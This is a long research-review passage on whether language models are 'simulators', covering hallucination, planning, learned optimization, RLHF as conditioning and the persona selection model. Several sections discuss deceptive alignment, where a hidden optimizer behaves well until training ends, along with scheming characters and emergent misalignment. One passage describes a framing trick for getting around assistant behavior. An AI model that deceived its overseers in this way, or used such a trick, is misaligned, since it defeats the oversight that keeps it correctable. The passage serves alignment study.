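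Tests with other designs have found little evidence of self-recognition. In *Self-Recognition in Language Models*, Davidson, Surkov and colleagues (2024) had ten models write questions that might help them pick out their own answers. None of the models picked out its own answers consistently, and they seemed to choose whichever answer they considered best. In *Know Thyself?* (2025), models performed close to chance when they had to name which of ten models had written a text, and most of them rarely claimed a text as their own.

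*Represented but misread* (2026) argues that a model's answers can fail to reflect distinctions it represents internally, so direct questions may miss them. Still, accumulated errors are enough to explain the rise in entropy that Cao and colleagues measured in base models, without any such recognition.

### Reviews of films that don't exist

Invented facts resemble the invoice code. The people who wrote the training text usually knew their subject, so a model that lacks the facts will often predict best by guessing in the same confident style. *You're not a simulation, 'cause you're hallucinating*, posted in February 2023, illustrates this with film reviews. People who haven't seen a film rarely reply to a question about it, and few people ask about films that don't exist, so the training text contains many opinions and few admissions of ignorance.

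In another example from the post, ChatGPT did not make up details about an imaginary website when asked about it directly, but did when asked to compare it with a second imaginary website. Comparisons of websites are common online, so this result fits the same explanation.

Defenders of the framing offered other descriptions. One said that ChatGPT was simulating a skewed sample of people, those who have an answer. Another discussed a review by Spock, the famously truthful *Star Trek* character, of an invented film, *The giant that came to tea*. This commenter said that ChatGPT could be simulating Spock in a world where the film exists, and saw no reason to prefer a world without it, since Spock is fictional anyway.

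These descriptions fit the reviews, but they would have fit other outputs equally well. If ChatGPT had written that it had never heard of the film, a defender could have said it was simulating Spock in a world without the film. The commenter admitted that such a defense is possible in essentially all cases. We therefore can't use the reviews to choose between "simulator" and "predictor". The commenter sensibly concluded that people should use the various framings for inspiration but unpack them before any serious analysis.

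### Copying, recalling and inventing

Later work supports Barnes's claim that a network does different things when it copies a quotation from the prompt and when it invents one. Attention heads are the parts of a transformer that carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality* (2024) identifies a small set of these heads that copy material from the input to the output. Their activity helps explain whether a model is faithful to its input or makes something up.

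Facts about a film are a different case, because the network has to recall them from its weights. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) asked two Gemma 2 models about films, songs, cities and basketball players. They labeled a name as known if the model got at least two facts about it right and as unknown if it got them all wrong. They then used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a network's activations into simpler features, to look for features that distinguish the two groups. In the base model, one feature was active for "12 Angry Men" and another for "20 Angry Men", a film that doesn't exist.

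They also changed these features in the chat version of the smaller model while asking it 100 questions about unknown names. Strengthening the "unknown" feature made it decline to answer nearly every time. Strengthening the "known" feature made it decline slightly less often, and in one case it invented facts about a made-up player it had previously declined to discuss. The effects were weaker in the larger Gemma model and in a Llama model.

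The features came from the base model, so next-token training alone had produced a signal for unfamiliar names. Later training appears to have repurposed this signal to make the chat model decline to answer. A base model can therefore write a confident review of a film even though its activations indicate that the title is unfamiliar.

Such signals can help detect invented names as a model writes. The probes in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (2025) caught at best about two-thirds of the invented names in long answers, while wrongly flagging 10 percent of the real ones. At the same false-alarm rate, using the entropy of the model's predictions caught only about 30 percent. A commenter on the film reviews had anticipated this weakness, noting that a model may be unsure of the next word only because the same correct answer can be worded in many ways.

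The signals are much less useful when a false statement draws on something the model has learned. For example, a model might say that a famous scientist was born in the city where she worked. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) found that errors based on such associations produce internal states that overlap with those for correct answers. For Llama models, methods that relied on these states scored between 0.48 and 0.69, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Developers can use the signal for unfamiliar names to make an honest character admit that it hasn't heard of a film, but that signal would give little warning that the character was about to name the wrong birthplace.

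## Can training on prediction produce goal-directed optimization inside the network?

janus called GPT a simulator on the condition that the trained network pursues prediction and hasn't picked up some other goal. If the condition fails, a rollout could portray a helpful librarian while the network that writes her lines works toward something the librarian has never heard of.

People who argue about this often run together three things a network might do:

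- prepare for later tokens, by working something out at one point in a text because it will help further on;
- search, by considering several options and picking one by some criterion;
- have goals about the world, so that its output depends on the effects the output will have.

A sudoku-solving program searches thousands of options, but its answer doesn't depend on what anyone will do with it. So evidence that a language model prepares or searches is not by itself evidence that it has goals.

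### What training can reward

Training uses the gradient to adjust each of the network's weights in the direction that lowers the loss. The gradient does not reinforce a behavior that makes no difference to the loss on any training text.

janus relied on this in *Simulators* when they argued that GPT has no incentive to steer its text or resist shutdown. Log loss scores each prediction by itself, whatever happens next, and janus called this pressure "deontological", after the view in ethics that judges actions by something other than their consequences.

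In the comments, Adam Jermyn, who had written about using predictive models safely, said that he disagreed or perhaps hadn't understood. He had in mind a model that gives up some accuracy on the current token if that makes the next one easier to predict. janus replied that the answer depends on which of two ways the model does this, because training rewards only one of them.

Suppose the training text is "Tom sold boats", with three tokens.

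1. From "Tom", the network computes activations, and from these a prediction for the second token.
2. From "sold", it computes more activations. Attention lets it use the ones from "Tom" as well, and the result is a prediction for the third token.
3. Training compares the two predictions with "sold" and "boats" and adds up the losses.

What the network computes at "Tom" can therefore change the total loss by two routes:

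activations at "Tom" → prediction for token 2 → loss on "sold"

activations at "Tom" → activations at "sold" → prediction for token 3 → loss on "boats"

Because of the longer route, training can favor a network that uses some of its capacity at "Tom" to help predict "boats" later. If this raises the loss on "sold" by 0.02 nats and lowers the loss on "boats" by 0.05 nats, the total loss falls by 0.03 nats. janus had conceded this point in a footnote to the essay.

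But during training, the network's prediction for token 2 does not affect token 2 itself. The training text has "sold" in that position even if the network gave "sold" a probability of 1 percent. Predictions affect which tokens appear only when a program uses the network to generate text, and by then the network is no longer learning.

A fork in a text shows what the missing link does. Suppose that half of the documents with a certain opening continue with "north" and half with "south". After "north" the next token is always the same, while after "south" it is one of eight equally likely tokens. A network that preferred easy text might lean toward "north":

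| Probability given to "north" | Training loss at the fork | Training loss on the next token | Average uncertainty about the next token in a rollout |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 1.04 | 1.04 |
| 0.9 | 1.20 | 1.04 | 0.21 |

Assigning more probability to "north" would make the network's own rollouts much easier to predict. During training, however, it raises the loss by half a nat without any offsetting benefit, because half of the documents still continue with "south".

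Jermyn accepted this, but said that a model might still generalize in a way that leads it to make self-fulfilling prophecies, even though training doesn't select for that. janus agreed, and described a habit of asking which factors that affect the loss can be changed by the system during training. For GPT, these include its activations but not the training text.

Another reader of the essay described a slower route, in which people publish text that models have written and developers train later models on it. The reader asked whether it would be a bad idea to prompt a model to play a misaligned agent who knows this and wants to influence its successors, and to repeat the process billions of times. janus thought it probably would be. Gradient descent doesn't optimize for this influence either, because each training run treats its text as fixed. But a character who understood the route could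 try to use it, even if the network had never been rewarded for doing so.

### Preparing for later tokens

Barnes had once made the opposite mistake to Jermyn's. In *‘simulator’ framing and confusions about LLMs*, she wrote that for a while she had thought that everything the network does at a given position served the prediction at that position. She then realized that transformers also have an incentive to compute things early that will help them later. She added that this might indirectly affect the tokens they output early on, though she guessed that the effect wasn't large.

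A commenter called porby didn't find this worrying. In porby's view, GPT-like models can look ahead when that helps with the current prediction (they lack "myopic perception"), but training gives them no reason to distort the current prediction for the sake of a later one (they have "myopic action").

Someone else replied that looking ahead needn't help with the current prediction at all, and porby accepted the correction. Their example was the induction head, an attention head that continues a sequence that appeared earlier in the text. Suppose a story mentions "Ada Finch" and, two pages later, "Ada" again. At the first "Finch", another head has stored the information that the preceding token was "Ada". At the second "Ada", the induction head finds the position with that information and raises the probability of "Finch". The stored information is of little use for predicting what follows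 the first "Finch", so the network stores it mostly for later predictions.

Turner and Habryka discussed the same point in the review thread under janus's essay. Habryka had written that the most interesting thing about GPT-4's training objective was how myopic it is. Turner objected that the gradient from a late token flows back through attention to the computation at the first position. Habryka agreed that he had overstated his claim but still thought, without much confidence, that "myopic" was right in the sense that mattered. They could both be right, since Turner was describing how training shapes the network's computation and Habryka seems to have cared more about what the network's outputs are for.

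How much language models prepare for later tokens is an empirical question. In *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, Wu, Morris and Levine (2024) compared two explanations for why early activations contain information about later tokens. A network might compute something early because it will be needed later, which they called pre-caching. Or the features most useful for the current prediction might also happen to be useful later, which they called breadcrumbs.

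To tell pre-caching from breadcrumbs, they trained some networks that could still read their earlier activations, but blocked the gradient that would adjust those activations to help with later tokens. If an ordinary network does much better than one of these, it must have been pre-caching. On an artificial task that required preparation, the ordinary networks clearly learned to prepare. On natural language, the results fitted the breadcrumbs explanation better, although pre-caching increased with model size.

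This is consistent with the induction head. Storing information about the preceding token also helps slightly with predicting the next token, since two tokens predict it better than one does. A network might therefore learn to store that information even without a training signal from later predictions.

Rhyming verse gives a model more to prepare for. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied the internal features of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku as it completed a couplet. The first line ended in "grab it", and the model ended the second in "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the model began the second line. When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", the model wrote a different line ending in "habit". When they inserted a feature for "green", it wrote a line that led up to "green".

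As with the altered boards in Othello-GPT, the interventions show that the network used the early activity to build the line. This is preparation and perhaps a rudimentary form of search, since the network had two candidates before it started the line. The experiment didn't establish how it chose between them. It also didn't show that next-token prediction alone produces such planning, because Claude 3.5 Haiku had also been trained as an assistant. The plan covered only one line of verse.

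### Search and learned optimizers

The theory behind the stronger worry is older than the simulator framing. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) defined an optimizer as a system that internally searches through possible outputs, plans or strategies for ones that score well on an objective represented inside the system. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it isn't an optimizer, because it doesn't search for ways to do so.

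Training is an optimizer because it searches for a network with a low loss. If the network it finds also searches according to some criterion, that network is a learned optimizer, and its criterion may differ from the loss. The best-known comparison is evolution, which selected our ancestors for leaving descendants but produced people who search for good food and interesting work and often use contraception.

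janus had no quarrel with the idea that language models search. In reply to a comment about finding a cure for Alzheimer's disease, they wrote that GPT models probably already do some search internally and will do more of it as they grow. In a footnote they reported on a later conversation with Gwern Branwen, whose remark about role-playing they had criticized. His perspective, as janus now understood it, might imply that a model able to predict a changing world has to learn the same kind of optimization that agents use.

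The comment about Alzheimer's had quoted an old post of Steiner's. He had written that GPT-3, if trained on medical textbooks and asked for a cure, would output what people have said about curing the disease, because it cannot search for a treatment nobody has described. janus thought this was a real difficulty but saw ways around it. For example, a model with better concepts than ours might need only an "intuitive" step to find a cure. Steiner replied that whatever produces such an answer might be an optimization process, and could produce dangerous solutions too. He said that simulating a person who writes in a diary is safe, but simulating someone who quickly cures Alzheimer's is not safe by default, because no human reasons like that.

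So far the clearest cases of optimization inside a transformer are much humbler. Von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, studied networks that see a few pairs of inputs and outputs from an unknown linear rule and then have to give the output for a new input. One way to do this is to start with a weight w of zero and take a single step of gradient descent on the average squared error (halved, as is customary). With N pairs (xᵢ, yᵢ) and a step size η, the step gives

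w = (η/N) × Σ yᵢxᵢ

and the prediction for a new input x is

wx = (η/N) × Σ yᵢ(xᵢx)

For example, with the pairs (1, 2) and (2, 4) and a step size of 0.4, w is 0.2 × (2 + 8), or 2, and the prediction for an input of 3 is 6.

The second formula adds up the known outputs, each weighted by how well its input matches the new one. A simplified attention layer, called linear attention, computes this kind of sum. The researchers first worked out by hand what weights would make such a layer carry out the step. They then trained layers from scratch, and these gave nearly the same predictions as the hand-built version. Deeper networks behaved like several steps of a somewhat improved method. In a 2023 follow-up, *Uncovering Mesa-Optimization Algorithms in Transformers*, von Oswald and colleagues found similar steps in networks trained to predict the next element of a sequence, which is closer to what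 a language model does.

This meets the 2019 definition of optimization, at least loosely, because the network improves an internal rule according to a criterion. The criterion is how well the rule fits the examples in the prompt, so the learned objective agrees with the training objective and doesn't concern the world beyond the prompt. It is uncertain how far the result carries over to real language models. Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023) compared in-context learning with gradient descent in a LLaMA model and found that they behaved differently. For instance, changing the order of the examples in a prompt affects the model's answers differently from how it affects gradient descent on the same examples.

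Chess comes closer to what people usually mean by search. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur et al., 2024) examines the network in Leela Chess Zero, a strong open-source program. Leela normally combines its network with an explicit search through future positions, but the researchers studied the network choosing moves alone, in a single pass.

The researchers replaced the network's activations for one square with those from a slightly different position and measured how its choice of move changed. Some of the largest effects came from squares that mattered only later, such as the one where the player's following move would land. In positions where the network favored a single line of play, a simple probe could also predict the best move two turns ahead from the network's activations with 92 percent accuracy.

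The network evidently represents future moves and uses them to choose the present one. This goes well beyond preparation but doesn't quite prove search, since following one promising line is different from comparing many, and the researchers claimed only look-ahead. The result is also limited as evidence about language models, because Leela learned from games against itself rather than from a fixed dataset. However, its network learns to choose moves largely by predicting which ones the explicit search will select, so a network can learn to look ahead by predicting the output of a system that does.

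Next-token training can also fail to teach useful planning. Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, gave networks a map of several paths that start at one point and never meet again, and had them write out the path to a given endpoint. Only the first step is hard, because after that the network just follows the path it chose.

In training, the text always contained the right first step. The networks learned to follow whichever path the text was already on. This gave them a low loss on every later step but almost no signal about how to choose the first one. When they had to produce the first step themselves, they did no better than guessing, which with five paths means succeeding one time in five. The task became easy when the researchers had networks write the path backward from the endpoint, since there is only one way back.

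The cause is the fixed training text, which also keeps a model from steering. The text never included what happens after a wrong first step, so training did little to make the networks work out the consequences of one. A language model trained on many kinds of text has other chances to learn to plan, and this experiment doesn't rule out that it does. But the result is evidence against assuming that a model with low loss has learned to plan in general.

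### From search to goals

janus ended the reply to Jermyn with a caveat that often drops out of later accounts. "Training incentives are just training incentives though, not strict constraints on the model's computation", they wrote. Nobody understood models like GPT well enough, in janus's view, to guarantee that they don't care about the effects of their predictions or won't come to care about them. There might be reasons to expect one acquired goal over another, but janus didn't know of any convincing ones. The essay has a footnote to the same effect. If GPT did form preferences about the consequences of its output, it isn't clear that they would concern text prediction.

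This weakens some conclusions drawn from the essay. Victoria Krakovna, an AI safety researcher, asked in the comments about the "sharp left turn", a scenario in which an AI suddenly becomes much more capable and its good behavior doesn't keep up. As she understood it, a pure simulator would stay aligned through such a change because it remains myopic, so only the simulated agents would be a concern. But the argument about the missing link shows only that training doesn't reward steering, which doesn't guarantee that a network trained this way stays myopic as it becomes more capable.

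Barnes suggested that a network might stop being a pure simulator if a simulated agent were distilled into it. She thought this might be fairly easy to do and could happen by accident. She had the impression that janus saw a large gulf between the model and the agents it simulates, and she thought this was true in important ways.

A model that knows a great deal about language models might start to predict text on the hypothesis that the text is the output of a language model trying to predict its training data as accurately as possible. This hypothesis could improve its predictions by letting it reason about what sort of documents end up in a training set. If the model used the hypothesis everywhere, every prediction would come from one simulated agent whose goal is to predict well, and this agent would write all the model's stories without appearing in them as a character.

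Reasoning about how training text was selected could improve a model's predictions. For example, developers usually filter out pages of gibberish before training, so a model given forty random characters could infer that the gibberish will probably end soon, since the filter would otherwise have removed the page. But a model could also learn this directly, because long runs of gibberish hardly ever occur in its training text. An agent inside the network would improve prediction only where the training text has too few examples to learn the pattern directly and the model can work it out by reasoning.

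Barnes called the idea "pretty speculative". She was unsure how much accuracy a model would gain from the hypothesis and how capable it would have to be before the hypothesis was worth using. But she thought this would probably happen before models simulated physics or printed the contents of particular computers. One commenter agreed that this would be a problem, but took janus to be describing a gulf between what we should ascribe to the model and what we should ascribe to its characters. On that reading, the gulf implies nothing about how small a change would turn one sort of network into another.

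### The demon in the predictor

A month after Barnes's post, the blogger Scott Alexander introduced the framing to a much larger audience in *Janus' Simulators*. He imagined a person trying to predict the text of an old manuscript as accurately as possible, who might phone the librarian at Oxford and ask. He wrote that GPT doesn't consider such options, though it may be smart enough to, and he didn't expect later versions to consider them either. One possible answer he listed to whether GPT is dangerous was that pure GPT is nothing to worry about, but further training might make it simulate a dangerous agent.

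Adam Scherlis replied within days, on 31 January 2023, with *Inner Misalignment in “Simulator” LLMs*. He liked most of Alexander's account, but he thought that simulators and their characters can each go wrong in two ways. Someone can ask for the wrong thing (a failure of outer alignment), or ask for the right thing and get a system that secretly pursues a different goal (a failure of inner alignment).

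The first kind of failure is familiar in characters: a company trains a model to give answers that look truthful to a hurried rater, and ends up with a flatterer. His example of the second kind is a prompt that introduces a document by "Joe", who has answered every question about an invented science correctly. A very powerful model might predict that Joe is most likely a schemer who has been earning people's trust, and continue the document accordingly.

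In both cases the simulator predicts text accurately, but accurate prediction isn't what its users need. Scherlis counted this as the simulator's own failure of outer alignment.

The remaining case worried him most. One can think of training as a search through possible programs for one that predicts text well. The search might find a program that simulates a demon called Azazel, tells him that he is inside a language model, shows him the text so far, and outputs whatever he says. Azazel wants paperclips. During training he predicts every token as well as he can so that the search keeps the program. Later, once people rely on the model for important decisions, he recognizes from the prompts that training is over and starts pursuing his own goal.

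Until then the model would portray its characters as well as any other model, so Scherlis thought there might be few warning signs. He concluded that the simulator framing adds a new, probably easier set of alignment problems without removing the old one. janus could have agreed, since the condition about inner alignment excludes Azazel. The dispute is over how likely that condition is to hold.

Hubinger and colleagues had called such behavior deceptive alignment and named three conditions for it. The learned optimizer must have a goal that extends beyond the current update to the network, know that training is selecting it for some objective, and expect that selection to end. A large language model could learn the necessary facts about training from its training text. A goal that extends beyond one update is harder to explain, because the texts are separate and training on each one rewards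 only the prediction of its own tokens.

### Would training find a demon?

One reader of Scherlis's post said that a clever demon who predicts text for ulterior reasons didn't seem simple at all, and that a program that just predicts text would almost have to be simpler. Scherlis had claimed only that a demon who wants paperclips is simpler to specify than an angel who wants to solve the problem, and he left the explanation for later.

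To quantify the objection, suppose each additional bit in a program's description halves its chance of turning up. A program that needs 100 bits to describe Azazel's goal is then 2¹⁰⁰ times less likely than the same program without the goal. But there are about 2¹⁰⁰ different goals of that length. If most of them would give a demon a reason to cooperate during training, the programs with those goals are together about as likely as the program without a goal. A demon's likelihood therefore depends less on the length of its goal than on whether a mind that reasons its way to each prediction has a shorter description than the many particular rules that would predict equally well. Nobody knows which description is shorter for text.

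Another commenter rejected the premise because training makes many small adjustments, each of which tends to improve prediction a little, rather than picking programs at random and keeping one with a low loss. A half-built Azazel, who can't yet plan for the end of training, would therefore have to improve prediction too. Any computation he used for paperclips would also be unavailable for predicting the next token, unless the network had computation to spare.

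The longest argument in the thread was over whether good prediction requires general search. One side argued that a network with a world model still has to find the relevant part of that model and translate it into words, and that as the world model grows, this would take general problem-solving, with goals nobody chose. The other side argued that the network has no separate stage where a search could do the translating. They cited the "logit lens", a technique that turns a transformer's intermediate activations directly into next-token predictions, which are already sensible well before the last layer.

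The first commenter answered that each layer might do a little of both the modeling and the translating. Their opponent then compared a language model to a huge, fuzzy lookup table of mostly shallow patterns, where every pattern that matches the text contributes to the prediction. The first commenter didn't dispute this for current models, but thought it showed that such models couldn't reach general intelligence, and that designs that could would need search and would bring back the danger.

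That concession narrows the disagreement. In early 2023, both doubted that the language models of the time contained an Azazel. The answer for later models depends on whether systems of the same design can get much more capable without learning to search. The experiments on rhymes and chess suggest that a transformer can do more planning in a single pass than the lookup-table picture implies, though they found nothing like a general-purpose search.

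One participant gave probabilities, which is rare in this debate. They were more than 90 percent confident that training tends to produce learned optimization in some weak sense, and 75 percent confident that GPT-like networks without further training don't tend to become learned optimizers that act as agents. They wrote that evolution shows an optimization process can produce agents, since it produced humans, but that it worked under very different conditions. These probabilities were personal guesses, but the distinction they make between search and goals fits the experiments, which have found preparation and some search but no goals about the world, though none was designed to look for such goals.

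A test for one particular goal, a preference for text that is easy to predict, is fairly simple to describe. Researchers would find many forks like the one between "north" and "south" and compare the probabilities a base model gives when reading human text with those it gives in its own rollouts. A model that steers toward easy text should favor the easier branch in its rollouts but not in the human text. Ordinary errors would also shift the probabilities, but there is no obvious reason for those shifts to consistently favor the easier branch.

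The measurements by Cao and colleagues already count against a preference for easy text in base models. But Azazel doesn't want easy text. He would give the same probabilities as an honest predictor at every fork until a prompt convinced him that training was over, so a researcher would have to write such a prompt to catch him.

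## How the objections apply to assistants trained by reinforcement learning

Most people who use a language model use an assistant, which developers have trained well beyond next-token prediction. Alex Lawsen was surprised that *Simulators* gave such low priority to one form of this training, reinforcement learning from human feedback. Lawsen understood that Conjecture had a low opinion of the technique, but thought that was more reason to work out how it affects a simulator. One fairly harmless possibility was that further training makes certain characters appear in response to more prompts, without changing which characters the network can portray.

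janus replied that the question was "very high priority" and that Conjecture already had a project on it, which was the main reason the essay didn't emphasize it. They cited a theoretical result suggesting that RL can leave a simulator intact, then explained why they thought actual practice did not.

### When RL amounts to conditioning

In RL from human feedback, people compare pairs of texts, and developers train a reward model to predict which text a person will prefer. The language model then learns to write texts that the reward model scores highly.

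Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, point out that if a model is trained only to maximize the reward model's score, and one text has the highest score, the best strategy is to write that text every time. This is true even if the reward model captures human preferences perfectly. For example, a model trained this way to write stories would end up writing the same story every time.

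Developers can prevent this by subtracting a penalty for departing from the base model. The usual measure of departure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. To compute it, take the texts the trained model writes and average the logarithm of how many times more probable each is under the trained model than under the base model. If π₀ is the base model's distribution over texts, π the trained model's, r(x) the reward for a text x, and b the weight of the penalty, training tries to maximize

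average of r(x) − b × KL(π, π₀)

The best possible solution is

π*(x) = π₀(x) × exp(r(x)/b) / Z

where Z is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. To see why, substitute π* into the objective, which then becomes b × ln Z − b × KL(π, π*). Nothing the model does can change Z, and a KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are equal. So the objective is highest when π equals π*.

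This has the form of Bayes's rule, with the base model as the prior and exp(r(x)/b) as the strength of the evidence for each text. The reward shifts probability among texts that the base model could already have written, as the answers did in the interview with two possible authors.

For example, suppose the base model writes in verse 1 percent of the time, and the reward is 1 for verse and 0 for anything else. With b = 1, the share of verse becomes

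0.01e / (0.01e + 0.99) ≈ 0.027

A lighter penalty makes much more difference:

| Penalty weight b | exp(1/b) | Share of texts in verse |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | 2.7% |
| 0.5 | 7.4 | 6.9% |
| 0.2 | 148 | 60% |
| 0.1 | 22,026 | 99.6% |

Writing verse every time would put the model ln 100, or 4.6 nats, away from the base model. The penalty would be 4.6 with b = 1, far more than the one point of reward, but only 0.46 with b = 0.1.

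Under the formula, training makes the model write verse more often but doesn't change the relative probabilities of different poems. If the base model is twice as likely to write a poem about ships as a poem about gardens, the trained model is too, because both poems earn the same reward. A user could get the same result from the base model by discarding most of its prose and sampling again. To that extent, the trained model is still a simulator in janus's sense, behaving as if it had been given a strong hint to write verse.

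But conditioning can also produce the steering that next-token training doesn't reward. Suppose that a story can turn "north" or "south" with equal probability, and the reward is 1 if it ends with the right answer to a riddle. The base model's stories do so 90 percent of the time after "north" and 30 percent after "south". As b gets smaller, the formula approaches the distribution of the base model's successful stories, in which the probability of "north" is

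0.5 × 0.9 / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3) = 0.75

The model now favors "north" because of what tends to happen later. Krakovna had noted in the comments that RL "creates agentic incentives on the simulator level as well". The example shows that this can be true even when RL produces exactly a conditioned base model.

### Why janus thought practice was different

janus first pointed to the size of the penalty. They regarded b = 1 as equivalent to conditioning on the reward model's criterion once. Anthropic had used a weight of 0.001, which amounts to updating on the same evidence 1,000 times, and some training might use no penalty at all.

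The effect is clearest when the reward takes many values. Suppose the base model is equally likely to write two poems, which the reward model scores at 1.00 and 0.99. With b = 1, the first becomes 1 percent more likely than the second. With b = 0.001, it becomes about 22,000 times more likely. The trained model then almost always writes the first poem rather than the second, because of a difference in score that is too small for readers to care about and perhaps due to an error in the reward model.

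Their second reason was that developers stop training a model long before it reaches the best solution, which is all the formula describes. The model's behavior when training stops may depend on which texts it happened to produce early on and on what its design makes easy to learn.

janus also cited the behavior of OpenAI's instruction-trained models, which often became almost deterministic. In their view, these models did not behave like the base model conditioned on any natural criterion. They thought there might be a way to do RL that preserves a simulator, but that OpenAI and Anthropic were not using it. In a later reply they suspected that the loss of variety came from a broader class of training methods than RL from human feedback.

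The formula predicts near-determinism when b is very small, so the two are consistent. Near-determinism does rule out gentler conditioning that would preserve most of the base model's variety. Another participant in the wider debate accepted that the models lose variety but considered this intentional, and thought that claims of further damage rested on cherry-picked examples. Losing variety is an improvement when, for example, a user wants the correct answer to a sum and the model stops giving wrong ones.

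Developers have since relied on the penalty even less. *Lecture 10* of the RLHF Book, an online textbook, describes an early method that raised the penalty's weight, b, when the model had drifted too far from the base model and lowered it when the model was too close. Developers later returned to a small fixed weight, and many recipes for training models to reason omit the penalty.

This doesn't necessarily mean the models move much further from their starting point. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) cites an experiment by Gao and colleagues in which an explicit penalty produced a higher score from the reward model at the same KL distance, but didn't improve the quality the score was supposed to measure. The penalty often made little difference compared with stopping training at a chosen distance. The standard RL method also limits how much the model changes at each step.

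However, a model can stay close to its base model without being a conditioned version of it. The KL distance measures how much the probabilities have changed, and many different changes can produce the same distance. Korbak and colleagues also acknowledge that their theory doesn't explain some regularities in real training, such as reward growing roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL distance. Their result shows that RL can preserve a simulator, but whether a particular assistant is still one depends on how its developers trained it.

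### Whether base models still matter

Shah limited his forecasting rule to base models and left Habryka to decide how much this restriction should count against the essay. Habryka couldn't see the relevance of claims about base models, because he considered these models "basically irrelevant these days".

The restriction is a serious drawback. An assistant given the hurried pupil's homework will usually correct the mistakes instead of adding more, so anyone who applied the rule to it would be wrong about its basic behavior.

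But Habryka also distrusted claims about a model's thinking that apply only after further training, since the vast majority of the data that shaped that thinking comes from base model training. This weakens his first point, because if an assistant gets most of its abilities from next-token prediction, what researchers learn about those abilities in base models should often apply to the assistant too. An assistant that corrects homework may rely on the same knowledge of pupils' mistakes that lets a base model reproduce them.

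nostalgebraist's review of janus's essay adds a distinction that is useful here. They complained that people mix up everything a model can simulate, how it responds to a particular prompt, and which behaviors a reward model scores highly. An assistant that refuses to write a villain's speech may still be able to write one, because its refusal reflects what its developers rewarded.

In one odd example, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, operating a computer under a person's supervision, wrote a comment under janus's essay describing a way to get around the model's usual assistant behavior. The method presents the task as displaying an existing file, complete with an author's name and a date. A model's account of its own workings is poor evidence, but users of base models would recognize the technique, since it changes what kind of document the model appears to be continuing.

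### The assistant as one character

Supporters of the framing can explain further training as making one character, the assistant, the network's default, while leaving it able to portray many others. In *the void*, nostalgebraist (2025) developed a version of this idea. As one reader summarized it, developers started with a character whose description left almost everything open, and the gaps filled up partly with what people had said about language models.

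A commenter inferred from nostalgebraist's argument that even though later training puts a lot of pressure on a model not to produce harmful output, many different characters would meet that requirement, including some that are deceptively misaligned. The commenter worried that writing about dangerous AI could influence which of these characters the model ends up portraying. Scherlis had also described the danger of deception, using the example of "Joe", who might be answering questions correctly only to earn people's trust.

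Another commenter, evhub, agreed with nearly everything in nostalgebraist's essay except the idea that talking about possible future alignment problems has a substantial effect. Some experimental evidence supports an effect. Tice and colleagues (2026) found that increasing the share of training text describing malign AI behavior made the resulting assistant behave worse, and adding more descriptions of good behavior made it behave better. Because they added this text deliberately, their result doesn't measure how much ordinary discussion contributes.

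Marks, Lindsey and Olah, who work at Anthropic, the maker of the assistant Claude, assembled the evidence for this kind of account in *The Persona Selection Model* (2026). They credit the idea to earlier writers, including janus. They propose that next-token training teaches a network to simulate many personas, and that later training refines one of them, called the Assistant. To predict the effect of a training example, they ask what sort of character would give that response to that prompt. Training on the example should make the Assistant more like that character.

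They use this to explain emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow bad behavior makes a model behave badly in unrelated situations. In experiments by Betley and colleagues (2025), models trained to write insecure code in response to simple programming requests began to express a desire to harm people or take over the world. Training on incorrect medical answers had similar effects in other experiments. A model trained to use archaic names for birds stated that the United States has 38 states, as it did for part of the nineteenth century.

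An invented calculation shows how this could work. Suppose that, before training, the network gives a 98 percent probability to the Assistant being a careful programmer, 1 percent to a careless one and 1 percent to a malicious one. They would write insecure code in response to an ordinary request 2, 30 and 60 percent of the time. Each insecure answer then changes the probabilities by Bayes's rule:

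| Insecure answers seen | Careful | Careless | Malicious |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 98% | 1% | 1% |
| 1 | 69% | 10% | 21% |
| 2 | 8% | 18% | 74% |

A malicious programmer would probably be malicious in other conversations too, so the bad behavior spreads. Real training doesn't follow Bayes's rule exactly, and nobody knows what probabilities a network starts with.

The account also predicts what should happen when the user asks for insecure code, perhaps for a security class. All three programmers would write it, so the code is no evidence of which one wrote it, and the probabilities should not change. Researchers confirmed this when they changed the prompts to request insecure code explicitly but kept the code examples the same, and the model did not become broadly misaligned. If the simpler explanation were right and insecure code itself corrupted the model, changing the request should have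 made little difference.

Studies of networks' internal activations support this. Wang and colleagues (2025) found a feature in GPT-4o that became more active in the misaligned versions, and adjusting this feature increased or reduced the bad behavior. The same feature was active when the network processed quotations from morally questionable characters in ordinary text. Lu and colleagues (2025) found a direction in several models' activations that distinguishes the Assistant from other characters. This direction also exists in the corresponding base models, where it seems to represent helpful, professional people. Later training thus appears to have selected a character from a range the network could already represent.

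Assistants also make claims about themselves that only a human character would make. A Claude model running a vending machine business told a customer it would deliver products in person, wearing a navy blazer and a red tie. This is stronger evidence of a human character than a friendly manner would be. Anthropic's *The persona selection model* acknowledges that the company trains Claude to be warm and conversational, but Anthropic probably had no reason to train Claude to claim that it wears clothes.

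The main weakness of this evidence is that the clearest experiments trained models on fixed examples of good or bad responses. This is close to next-token prediction, since the model again learns to reproduce text that someone else supplied. In long RL, a model instead tries many approaches of its own and learns from the score. The experiments don't show whether this process selects characters in the same way.

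### How the persona account handles failures

Marks and colleagues discuss some behavior that doesn't look like that of any human character. Assistants with advanced mathematical skills have claimed that 9.11 is greater than 9.9. When asked whether 3 + 5 = 8, Claude Haiku 4.5 reasoned that it does, answered that the equation was incorrect, then apologized and said it was correct. Researchers have also found strings of apparent nonsense that make models comply with harmful requests.

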